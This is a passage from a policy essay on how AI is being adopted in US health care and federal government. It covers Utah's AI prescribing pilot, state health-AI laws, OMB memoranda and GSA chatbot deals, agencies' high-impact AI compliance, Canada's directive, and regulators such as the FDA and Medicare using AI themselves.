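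The safeguards are stronger than those in Doctronic's original agreement. The office's FAQ says two independent doctors must approve each prescription in the first stage, which covers 100 patients. Before the app can send prescriptions directly, doctors must agree with it at least 95% of the time, and it must not have missed any "hard stop," such as a pregnancy. Doctors would then review prescriptions weekly and, in the last stage, check at least 10% each month. After a severe adverse event, the app would return to full human review.

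Utah approved two other pilots at about the same time. August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise plans. Neither had begun by early October. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that all three pilots could eventually run without human review.

An acne cream can do much less damage than a blood thinner, so there is a reasonable case for testing diagnosis on acne first. The sequence is still worrying because, although each pilot has to produce evidence before doctors step back, the state can approve a new kind of delegation before the previous pilot has produced any. In its slides, the state asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, warns in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's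 AI prescribing pilot* that once an institution has accepted a tool, its vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than the tool first received.

### Who is liable, and what the FDA has done

Patients keep the right to sue if an AI prescription harms them. The company must either carry malpractice insurance that covers its AI or insure itself, and a licensed doctor's name appears on every prescription. Under the 2024 law, the state isn't liable for any damages.

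In the Doctronic agreement, the licensing division promises not to enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a doctor who relies on the AI, if she is only the named prescriber for a renewal and never deals with the patient. That doesn't fit the office's FAQ, which also says the licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched." She could face a lawsuit over a renewal she never saw, but the state has largely given up its power to discipline her for allowing it. Mello found the contract unclear about Doctronic's own responsibility for injuries. The state's slides list clearer liability terms among later improvements.

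Utah can waive only its own rules, not those of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). An article from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that Doctronic's system meets the FDA's definition of a medical device. Doctronic considers its work part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and its executives wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The agreement makes the company responsible for obtaining any federal permits it needs.

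An FDA spokesperson said the agency had not authorized any AI chatbots and was committed to encouraging innovation while keeping patients safe. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes the FDA's approach as hands-off. In phase two, no clinician sees a recommendation before it takes effect, so the exemption for software that only advises clinicians would be hard to claim. The FDA could require prior approval but has so far chosen not to.

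### Whether Utah set the rules first

In one sense, Utah has a positive margin. About two months before the first patient used the system, the state had a binding agreement that included limits on drugs, monthly reports and a way to stop. Lock-in looks distant, because patients can still ask their doctors for renewals. The agreement also limits how many times a patient can renew a drug before seeing a clinician, so clinicians still do some of the work.

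Criticism also improved the rules. The separate thresholds, the shorter drug list and the board's AI working group all came after launch, and the working group now sees proposals before the state approves them. Davidson's idea that people can respond to problems as they emerge worked reasonably well here, while doctors still approved every renewal and mistakes were easy to correct.

But the pilot also shows how easily a state can remove a legal barrier to AI. Laws reserving prescribing for licensed people have been basic to American medicine for more than a century, yet Utah suspended its own for one company with three signatures over two days. The officials who signed had a duty to study new uses of AI, and the doctors most likely to object had no veto. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah should have demanded data on renewals before launch.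 The study in Doctronic's proposal, written by the company's own scientists, instead compared the AI with doctors in 500 urgent-care visits, where the top diagnosis matched in 81% of cases.

The state could have required the medical board's consent before each new phase and still kept most of the sandbox's benefits. The requirement would have slowed the pilot by perhaps a few months. A board of doctors has a financial interest in keeping renewals with doctors, so the law could let the state overrule it in a published decision that answers its objections.

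Utah's detailed rules also cover only AI that is openly allowed to prescribe. So many doctors already use AI that their informal use of chatbots probably affects far more patients than all of Utah's pilots together. No one has to count a doctor's first 250 cases with a chatbot or measure how often she disagrees with it.

### States move in different directions

Tanner reports that state legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and that 33 had become law across 22 states by the end of July. Legislatures can act while adoption is still under way, but they don't agree on which decisions people should still make.

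The gap between the rules and how people use AI is widest in therapy. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, though licensed therapists can still use it for administrative work. Nevada had passed similar limits two months earlier. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI and restricts how users' personal information can be used. The bans stop companies from selling AI as a therapist, but they probably do little about people who confide in a general chatbot.

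The rules on insurance denials come closest to assigning decision rights. Since January 2025, California has let only a licensed doctor or other qualified professional deny care as medically unnecessary. Texas bars automated systems from making such denials. Arizona's rule, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to use independent judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

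These laws could still leave the decision to software. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months using a program that flagged mismatches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the program was simple sorting software for low-cost claims. Because doctors signed those denials, a rule that only requires a doctor's decision would be hard to enforce against such a process. Regulators could check the time spent on each review, which insurers' computers record. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills directly, and those employers cover most Americans who get insurance through work.

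Differences between state rules slow some companies down. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that vendors facing 50 sets of rules may decide that small states aren't worth the trouble. But a company can also start where the rules are loosest and use its record there to persuade other states. Arizona and Texas already have sandboxes, and Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona.

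### Proposals to license AI

Some people want to replace temporary waivers with a permanent license for AI. Bressman supports a license that would require AI to meet common standards comparable to a doctor's years of training and testing. One of the long-term models in Utah's slides is a license that would follow FDA evaluation and a "digital residency" under state monitoring. A bill introduced in Congress in January 2025 would let AI prescribe drugs if a state authorized it and the FDA had cleared the product.

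The American Medical Association (AMA) opposes prescribing by AI altogether. It has warned that "prescription renewals aren't routine checkboxes," and in November 2026 it publicized a new policy that AI can't be licensed as a physician. The policy doesn't bind any state, though legislators often listen to doctors.

The Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, has written a model bill for licensing AI medical services. Legislators introduced versions in Idaho, Iowa and elsewhere, though the Idaho and Iowa bills appear to have failed. Cicero's health policy director attributes resistance mainly to economic fears among doctors and other health workers. They probably do have those fears, but that doesn't rebut Smith's point that a patient's health may have changed since the last prescription.

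The model bill would grant a license by default if the state didn't decide on an application within 90 days. The deadline would give companies some protection from an agency that ignores them. But it would also reverse the effect of regulatory delay, which under current law leaves prescribing with people. If an office had too few staff to examine 40 applications in 90 days, it would end up licensing the ones it hadn't examined.

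## Civilian government: adoption by order and at a discount

Utah removed a legal barrier to AI for one company at a time. The US federal government can remove such barriers for about two million civilian employees at once, because it employs them, buys their software and writes most of the rules on how they may use it. Since April 2025 it has used all three powers to speed up adoption.

### Two memoranda from the budget office

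Russell Vought, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sent agencies two memoranda on April 3, 2025. In M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), he ordered them to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" that hold back AI. Each agency had 60 days to name a chief AI officer, whose duties include promoting adoption, and the largest had 180 days to write a strategy for removing barriers. Agencies also had to let officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept the risk of using a system, so that fewer decisions would wait for senior officials.

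The same memorandum sets safeguards for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect things like people's rights, safety or access to government services. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its impact and have someone who didn't develop it review the assessment. It must then monitor the system, train the staff who operate it, provide suitable human oversight and, when appropriate, let people appeal to a human. Agencies had 365 days to comply or stop using the system. A chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, and small, short pilots are exempt.

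On paper, these safeguards are among the better in any sector, since they cover both training and appeals. But M-25-21 binds only the executive branch. It gives the public no rights, so a claimant can't sue an agency for ignoring it, and a later budget director can rewrite it. Vought replaced a memorandum that was barely a year old. The Biden administration had required similar safeguards by December 1, 2024, so the new deadline of April 3, 2026 gave agencies another 16 months.

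Vought's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, covers purchasing. According to the OECD, M-25-22 requires contracts to protect agencies against vendor lock-in and to stop vendors from training public models on non-public government data. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* reports that it applied to solicitations issued after October 1, 2025. By then the government had announced its first cheap chatbot deals.

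### Chatbots for a dollar or less

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies can use. In August 2025, GSA (2025) and OpenAI announced that any federal agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise for a year for $1. A GSA spokesperson says in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* that the usual government price had been $191 per user a year. At that price, an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000. It would have had to defend a purchase of that size in a budget meeting, but hardly anyone questions a $1 purchase.

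Other suppliers made similar offers under the same program, OneGov. GSA's *OneGov IT* lists the first prices below.

| Product | First price | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | $1 per agency | From October 2026, 50% off pay-per-use prices until the end of 2028 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | $1 per user | A one-month extension, then 40% off pay-per-use prices |
| Gemini (Google) | $0.47 per agency | Two extensions, the latest to February 28, 2027 |
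| Copilot (Microsoft) | Free for the first year | End dates vary |
| Grok (xAI) | $0.42 per agency | First deal runs to March 14, 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | First deal runs to March 31, 2027 |

By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders that made AI tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). Eric Ueland, an OMB official, said that in 2025 more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees (FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Many of those employees may rarely open it, but formal procurement, which should be one of the stronger kinds of friction, delayed these tools very little.

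GSA credits the AI deals with $1.4 billion in savings, or about $400 for each employee with access. That is a real saving only if agencies would otherwise have bought the same licenses at the normal price, which seems unlikely for most of those employees.

### How a cheap trial creates dependence

Jessica Tillipman, an expert on procurement law at George Washington University, thinks the main drawback of these deals appears later. During the trial, employees store projects in the chatbot and get used to how it works, and their managers start to plan work around it. When the trial ends, an agency considering another product has to weigh the disruption of switching as well as the price. Federal purchasing rules include a warning about suppliers who sell below cost to win a customer and recover the money afterwards. Tillipman argues that agencies' present leverage "will not survive renewal",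 so they should negotiate the later terms while they can still walk away.

Cancelling a chatbot contract may not stop government staff from using AI, because they can easily open another chatbot on their phones. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals said they had used AI tools that their organization hadn't approved.

Laura Stanton, then acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, argued for central buying in August 2026. When agencies negotiate separately, they duplicate purchases and accept different terms, and the government loses bargaining power. A single buyer can make suppliers compete, which should be fairly easy when several chatbots do much the same work.

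The 2026 renewals mostly support Stanton on price, since a supplier that was sure agencies couldn't leave would have less reason to offer such generous terms. OpenAI agreed to a 50% discount with no minimum order and waived a monthly fee of $15 per user (Will, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*, 2026). GSA's terms also include protection against other customers getting a better price and a review after one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic extended its $1 offer by a month (Will, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, 2026) before agreeing to its own discount. Google has twice postponed the end of its 47-cent deal (Will, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*, 2026).

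Tillipman still seems right about dependence on chatbots in general. Agencies that had paid almost nothing for ChatGPT now pay for every token, a word or piece of a word that the model processes. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, cites analysts who warn that such bills are hard to predict and that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost. Yet when GSA (2026) announced the new ChatGPT deal, 13 months after the first one, it wrote of "ensuring continued access to critical AI tools". A buyer who considers a product critical can still threaten to change suppliers, but a threat to stop using the product altogether isn't very credible.

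Paying by use might again slow adoption somewhat, because managers now have a reason to ask whether each use is worthwhile. It could also encourage offices to delegate more work to AI. Suppose a caseworker's 20 minutes on a claim cost an office $15 and a model can assess the claim for 50 cents. The office can then see a saving on every claim it hands over, which it could not see when it paid a flat fee for a general chatbot. The new ChatGPT prices have applied only since October 1, so it is too early to tell which effect is larger. GSA could help answer that question by publishing the usage data that OpenAI has to give it.

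### The deadline to comply or stop

By the April 3, 2026 risk management deadline for high-impact AI, agencies had been working on similar safeguards for two years. FedScoop asked 28 of them what they had done, and their answers, reported in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, varied widely.

| Response | Examples |
|---|---|
| Added detail | Veterans Affairs filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams |
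| Stopped or stepped back | Veterans Affairs retired four uses or moved them back to pre-deployment; Labor paused or ended any that fell short |
| Removed the label | Energy did so for two Microsoft Copilot tools; the Environmental Protection Agency for a records system |
| Left gaps | NASA had not finished an independent review; State gave no information on appeals for its two high-impact uses |
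| Posted no update | Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation |

The deadline had some effect, since Labor and Veterans Affairs apparently stopped using some systems. But M-25-21 sets no penalty for missing it, and several of the agencies that posted nothing make decisions that can seriously harm people. Justice and Homeland Security, for example, detain people.

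Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in July. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a license plate tracking tool back to pilot status, although it had been operating since September 2025, and deleted the tool's safeguard entries. Customs and Border Protection removed the high-impact label from an identity app for travelers without giving a reason, and erased the safeguards it had described. ICE had also been using a translation tool in immigration interviews for a year while the public inventory listed it as pre-deployment.

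More encouragingly, the July list shows that ICE retired the "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate how likely immigrants with pending cases were to abscond. ICE was evidently still able to give up the score after seven years of use. It didn't explain what its officers now use instead, so they may be making the judgment themselves or relying on another tool.

Smaller agencies may find it harder to provide the safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) warns that M-25-21 leaves each agency to build its own oversight, which favors those with money and technical staff. Some of the agencies with the least money or technical staff serve poor people.

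### The "principal basis" test

Many agencies avoided the safeguards by finding that their AI wasn't high-impact. M-25-21 lists uses presumed to be high-impact, such as deciding who gets a federal benefit or identifying criminal suspects. Agencies ruled that 110 uses they had placed in these categories were not high-impact, about one for every four that they did label high-impact. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who analyzed the data, told FedScoop that many agencies justified this by saying the AI's output was not a principal basis for the decision.

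The phrase has a sensible purpose. Without some such limit, an agency might have to assess the impact of a search box because a caseworker once used it to find a file. Homeland Security gave this kind of explanation for a visa database, calling it an advanced search function. The Biden administration's definition used the phrase too, but its list of presumed cases also covered AI that significantly influenced an outcome. Vought's list covers only AI that already serves as a principal basis, so the presumption adds very little to the definition. An official who doubts that an output is a principal basis can decide that the list does not apply.

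Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden policy, told FedScoop that the wording may confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She would ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which is much easier to answer. That test would cover many harmless tools, so agencies would need a quick way to clear them. The health department's reporting shows why some change is needed. FedScoop has questioned why the department lists few high-impact uses when the definition includes effects on human health.

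The test also depends on how much staff rely on the AI, which agencies rarely measure. Suppose two loan offices use the same software to recommend refusals. In one office, staff who disagree with a recommendation follow it 10% of the time, and in the other they follow it 90% of the time. The software is clearly a principal basis for decisions only in the second office, but both offices would fill in the form the same way. Under M-25-21, AI can be high-impact even when a person oversees the decision. The memo would work better if agencies had to treat any AI recommendation on a listed decision as a principal basis until a blind sample showed that staff often reach their own conclusions.

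In August 2026, by contrast, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, told agencies that using AI to write job announcements, evaluate applicants or check files before an offer usually isn't high-impact (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*). OPM reasons that if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the AI's work, the review provides the justification for the decision. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

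OPM is right that federal hiring needs to improve, and an official who did all this would still be making the decision. But an agency avoids testing and monitoring by assuming a careful review, and those checks could reveal whether anyone carries out that review. If 900 people apply for a job and a proper evaluation takes 15 minutes, independent review takes 225 hours. An office that adopted AI because it didn't have those hours is unlikely to have them afterwards. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, generally welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that an AI could summarize candidates and recommend one without triggering any of the safeguards.

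### A clause for new contracts

GSA has been writing standard terms for buying AI. Its draft required suppliers to use open data formats and provide tools for exporting the government's data, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, a note from the law firm Wiley. Lawfare reports that the draft would also have barred suppliers from restricting lawful government uses of their AI. That would remove another source of friction, since suppliers' policies can prevent lawful uses.

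Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to parts of a revised version of the clause (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). After two rounds of public comment, GSA issued the clause as a "deviation", which let agencies use it immediately while the formal rulemaking continued. It became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, 2026. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA had clarified what data suppliers must protect about the government's use of AI, and had cut most of a contested section on "unbiased AI principles". Tillipman and Anex-Ries considered the result an improvement.

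A deviation can help rules keep up with adoption because it makes rule-making easier, as OneGov did for buying. Even so, the clause became mandatory more than 18 months after M-25-22 and 14 months after the first $1 deal. Its terms on exporting data also help an agency change suppliers but don't help it work without AI. For that, the contract would have to come with a staffing plan, which procurement lawyers don't write.

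### What happened when agencies had to drop Claude

In late February 2026, after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. He gave agencies that needed time to phase the products out, such as the Defense Department, six months to do so. The order created a rough natural experiment in how hard it is for civilian agencies to give up an AI supplier.

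Replacing office chatbots was easy. By the following Monday, the State Department was moving its internal chatbot from Claude to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the health department had pointed its staff to ChatGPT and Gemini. GPT-4.1 was already almost a year old, so State apparently accepted an older model to make the change quickly. A federal judge blocked the order on March 26, so we can't tell how long a complete removal would have taken. Agencies had also had the cheap Claude deal for only about six months, so few could have built much around it.

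Claude soon returned to civilian government. Anthropic was extending its OneGov deal by September and had a new one in October, when Wilkinson said the company's relations with civilian officials appeared solid. The health department has also awarded Anthropic a no-bid contract.

The episode is good evidence that civilian agencies weren't locked in to one supplier's chatbot. It doesn't show whether they could take work back from AI, because nobody asked them to try, and State and the health department had another company's model ready to use. If staff had been letting Claude make some decisions, the switch may have changed a few outcomes without anybody noticing.

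An agency could measure how dependent it is on AI by turning off every AI tool in one office for a week, chosen at random, and recording how far the work falls behind and how many decisions come out differently. Such a drill would cause little disruption now, but much more in five years if the office has lost the ability to work unaided. OMB could require these drills for high-impact uses, as building codes require fire drills.

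### Canada's earlier and broader rule

Canada wrote its rule much sooner. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019, and departments had to comply from April 2020, more than two and a half years before ChatGPT's release. It covers technology that assists or replaces an official's judgment, so a department can't avoid the rule by arguing that its software only advises. This scope is close to the one Friedler proposes.

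Under Canada's directive, a department answers a questionnaire about its system, and the score assigns the system to one of four impact levels. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. The directive therefore set a rule on decision rights well before mass adoption, which gives Canada a positive margin on paper. Like M-25-21, it is an internal government policy that a later government can change.

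Compliance is harder to judge. Departments must publish their assessments, but they had published only a few dozen by late 2025, when the government's first public register listed more than 400 AI systems. Many of those systems don't help make decisions about people and so need no assessment, but the gap is wide enough to deserve an audit. Still, the register suggests that a broad definition hasn't stopped Canadian departments from adopting AI.

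Canada's immigration department divides decisions between software and officers in a way that other agencies could copy. The software sorts visitor visa applications and can find that a routine applicant meets the eligibility requirements, but it can't recommend a refusal, and only an officer can issue one. Most applicants have little reason to object to a quick approval, and the rule keeps people in charge of the decisions that do the most harm. It doesn't fully protect the remaining applicants, though, because an officer who spends all day on files the software didn't approve may come to expect something wrong with each of them.

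## Regulators that use AI in their own work

Slow adoption leaves time to set rules only if somebody writes them, and in many sectors that is a regulator. Regulators now use AI to review products, decide claims, choose whom to audit and draft rules. This could ease the pacing problem by helping agencies work faster and finish rules before lock-in. But the officials who decide which judgments should stay with people may get less practice at making such judgments. An agency that relies on AI for its own decisions may also find it awkward to forbid a hospital or an insurer to do the same.

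### The FDA's Elsa

The FDA has so far taken a hands-off approach to AI prescribing, but it quickly gave AI to its own staff. On June 2, 2025, almost a month ahead of schedule, it launched Elsa, an assistant for FDA employees from scientific reviewers to investigators. According to the FDA, more than 70% of staff were using Elsa voluntarily by that December. The FDA then added AI agents for more complex work, including pre-market reviews, inspections and compliance. In May 2026 it released Elsa 4.0 and merged more than 40 sources of application and submission data into one platform.

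*FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that some employees found Elsa accurate and helpful, while others got wrong answers. Officials said at a conference that month that Elsa could not hallucinate when staff used it on document libraries, according to RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals. In July, CNN reported that employees had caught Elsa citing studies that didn't exist, and the FDA's head of AI acknowledged that it could hallucinate.

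Omissions are probably a worse risk than invented studies. A reviewer can check in a minute whether a study exists, but if Elsa leaves a worrying side effect out of its summary of a 100,000-page drug application, the reviewer may have to read much of the application to notice.

### Medicare's WISeR program

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare and regulates the hospitals it pays, has delegated more openly. In January 2026 it began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) in six states, where it is due to run until the end of 2031. Doctors there need advance approval (prior authorization) for more than a dozen procedures, such as steroid injections in the spine. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) calls the model one of the largest expansions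 of prior authorization in the history of traditional Medicare.

CMS invited the private companies that review prior authorization requests to use AI, but a human clinician must review every denial. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the companies earn a share of the savings when Medicare doesn't pay a claim. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, puts that share at up to 20%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*. A company loses its payment if the doctor resubmits the request successfully or the patient wins an appeal, according to CMS, and poor quality scores also reduce its pay.

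These penalties may be too weak. If a procedure costs $2,000 and the company's share is 20%, the company earns $400 for a denial and nothing for an approval. If someone overturns the denial, it loses only the $400. In private Medicare plans, patients and doctors appealed only about 12% of denied requests in 2023, though they won more than 80% of those appeals. They may challenge more of WISeR's denials, because they can resubmit a request, which is easier than appealing. But unless they challenge most of the wrong denials, a company will usually keep its fee for a wrong one.

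The Electronic Frontier Foundation sued in March 2026 for records on Medicare's AI prior authorization experiment. The records show widespread delays and denials and include reports of harm to patients, according to *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026). *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) reports that the lawsuit revealed 5,944 denials and an 83-day wait. The number of denials doesn't show how many were wrong or how many began with an AI's recommendation.

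In October, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) published a second batch of more than 800 pages of records in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. The batch includes CMS's letters to four of the six contractors.

| Contractor | State | Problem that CMS raised by mid-March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon | New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days instead of three |
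| Zyter | Arizona | No decision letters to doctors or patients |
| Virtix Health | Washington | Blank or incomplete letters and questionable patterns of denials |
| Innovaccer | Ohio | Online portal not working a month after it was due |

Most of these problems are typical of a rushed launch. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* also attributes some of the delays to portal and billing faults, and only the letter to Virtix questions the denials themselves. But in an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved. However, CMS noticed the problems within three months, demanded corrections and threatened to withhold Innovaccer's pay.

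In May 2026, four months after WISeR began, GAO concluded that the notice launching it "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. GAO also found that the notice substantially affects the rights of patients and providers, so the Congressional Review Act required CMS to send it to Congress before it took effect. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal the notice.

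WISeR is still easy to stop. Medicare paid for these procedures without advance approval until 2026, so it could end the reviews without hiring anyone to take them over. A House committee approved a ban on funding the program. That bill stalled, but Congress could revive the ban when the current spending law expires on December 11.

### Choosing whom to audit

Tax agencies have used software to choose audits for decades, so there has been more time to discover their mistakes. In January 2023, Hadi Elzayn and colleagues estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, although it doesn't ask about race. The gap came largely from audits of people who claimed a tax credit for low-paid workers. The researchers traced much of it to software that looked for likely errors in claims and gave too little weight to how much tax was at stake.

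The IRS confirmed the disparity that May and promised to change how it selected these audits. It still had the staff and authority to do so. But a taxpayer who received an audit letter could not have discovered the pattern. Outside researchers found it using the government's own data.

Australia's tax office had a policy that called for data ethics assessments of its AI models, to catch problems early. In February 2025 the country's national auditor reported that the office had more than 40 models in use and that about three-quarters of them lacked a completed assessment. The problem was therefore poor compliance rather than slow rule-making.

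### Drafting and repealing rules

The US Transportation Department plans to have Google's Gemini draft regulations. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that he wanted rules to reach White House reviewers within 30 days. "We don't even need a very good rule," he added, according to ProPublica reporting cited in *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen. Employees feared that their job would be "to proofread this machine product," Tech Policy Press reports. The department has 4,000 fewer employees than before, including more than 100 fewer attorneys, according to *USDOT Plans on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Write Regulations* (2026), so fewer people are available to proofread the drafts.

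Other agencies use AI for narrower steps. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to judge whether each public comment supports or opposes a proposed rule, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). Ascher (2026) writes in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* that the Treasury has reported a tool that finds regulations to repeal and drafts the documents. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, proposed using a language model to rescind half of all federal regulations. One of its associates pitched a repeal tool called SweetREX to the housing department, but Public Citizen says it is unclear whether DOGE ever used the tool.

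The best argument for regulators using AI is that without it they may write no rule at all. Government Executive (2025) reports that a speaker at a 2025 event described "more of an exodus" than an inflow of staff into government. Ascher expects the next administration to have a lot to do and even fewer people to do it. AI could also help agencies find outdated or duplicate rules, as the National Academy of Public Administration suggests, which would make early mistakes easier to correct. Opponents of regulation already use AI. Southern California's air pollution authority rejected a plan to phase out gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it. That many comments could overwhelm an agency that reads each one by hand.

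In the logistic model, if AI cut the time to set a rule from five years to two and a half, the margin in the fast case (*k* = 1.5, lock-in at 50%) would rise from −1.9 years to +0.6.

AI probably can't save that much time. Skerry argues that the biggest obstacle to finishing rules is corporate and political opposition, which a quicker draft doesn't remove. A careless draft could also cause delays. If a court struck down the rule that took two and a half years, two years after it took effect, and the agency had to start again, a lasting rule would take seven years in total. Speed also helps people who want to remove safeguards, and several of the tools that agencies have described or considered are for repealing rules.

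### Reasons that a court can check

The Administrative Procedure Act requires US agencies to publish most proposed rules, respond to significant comments and explain their decisions. Courts compare the explanation with the record and can overturn a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The same standard applies to repeals. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the Transportation Department's repeal of a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts because the department hadn't explained it adequately.

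Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a labor group, warned at a July 2026 panel that courts may not be able to tell how an advanced AI system reached its result (Government Executive, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*). Her concern is reasonable when a rule relies on a model's prediction. It is less convincing when a model helps with drafting, because courts usually ask whether an official's stated reasons fit the evidence, not how the official thinks.

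A more serious problem is that judges treat a careful explanation as a sign that somebody thought carefully, but a language model can easily write one for a decision that officials have already made. Ascher notes that models will probably write weak but plausible arguments if users ask for them. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question from the census because it found the government's stated reason "contrived". Challengers had obtained internal emails and testimony that helped to show this, and a polished explanation alone would not have revealed it.

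Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told the July panel that contractors used to sort public comments by photocopying them and cutting them up, and that software now does the sorting quickly and rather effectively. But Ascher argues that agencies shouldn't use AI where checking its work takes as much effort as doing the work without it, and checking summaries of comments may take that much effort.

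Sampling helps less here than it does with benefits claims. Suppose a proposal draws 10,000 comments and staff need three minutes for each. Reading them all takes 500 hours, while reading a random sample of 500 takes 25 hours. Staff can tell from the sample whether the AI often misclassifies comments. But if only 20 comments raise a legal flaw that could invalidate the rule, the sample will contain one of them on average. Ascher suggests that agencies also test the AI on old rulemakings, where staff already know which comments mattered.

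Courts have had little chance to settle these questions, partly because outsiders may not know when an agency has used AI. In October 2025 the National Student Legal Defense Network sued to make the Education Department disclose how it had used AI in rulemaking, after the department appeared to have used AI to review and answer comments. Another lawsuit, over cancelled humanities grants, revealed that DOGE staff had asked ChatGPT to judge in under 120 characters whether each grant involved diversity, equity and inclusion. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warned the July panel that officials could just as easily tell AI to ignore comments that mention race or gender.

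### Which AI exchanges the government must keep

On August 21, 2026, the National Archives sent agencies its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. Under this guidance, AI prompts and answers can become federal records if, for example, officials rely on them in a decision, circulate them or save them in an agency system for official use. Using an AI platform doesn't by itself create a record. Research that an employee never uses probably doesn't count, and neither do exchanges she keeps only for her own convenience.

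Even when AI material counts as a record, an agency may not have to keep it for long. The National Archives lets agencies destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists.

The guidance treats AI exchanges much like rough notes. That is reasonable for minor requests such as fixing a comma, but a chatbot, unlike rough notes, often proposes a decision. To estimate how often staff defer to AI, an auditor needs both the final decision and the AI's first answer, which the agency may be free to discard. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) warn in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies that create no records of their AI interactions effectively shield their decisions from oversight. The National Archives could require agencies to keep the prompts and first drafts behind any published rule until the time for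 legal challenges has passed, and storing them would cost very little.

### Borrowing limits from the law on agencies

Legislatures already delegate decisions to agencies that know more than they do and may not share their goals. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, proposes applying the law that controls these agencies to AI systems that help govern AI. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and Caputo would likewise delegate to AI only for specific, limited purposes. Humans might always need to write or closely oversee some decisions, such as critical risk thresholds. The AI would have to give reasons and consider public comments. It could, for example, do the technical work of proposing when a company must test a model for dangers, and an accountable person would accept or reject the proposal.

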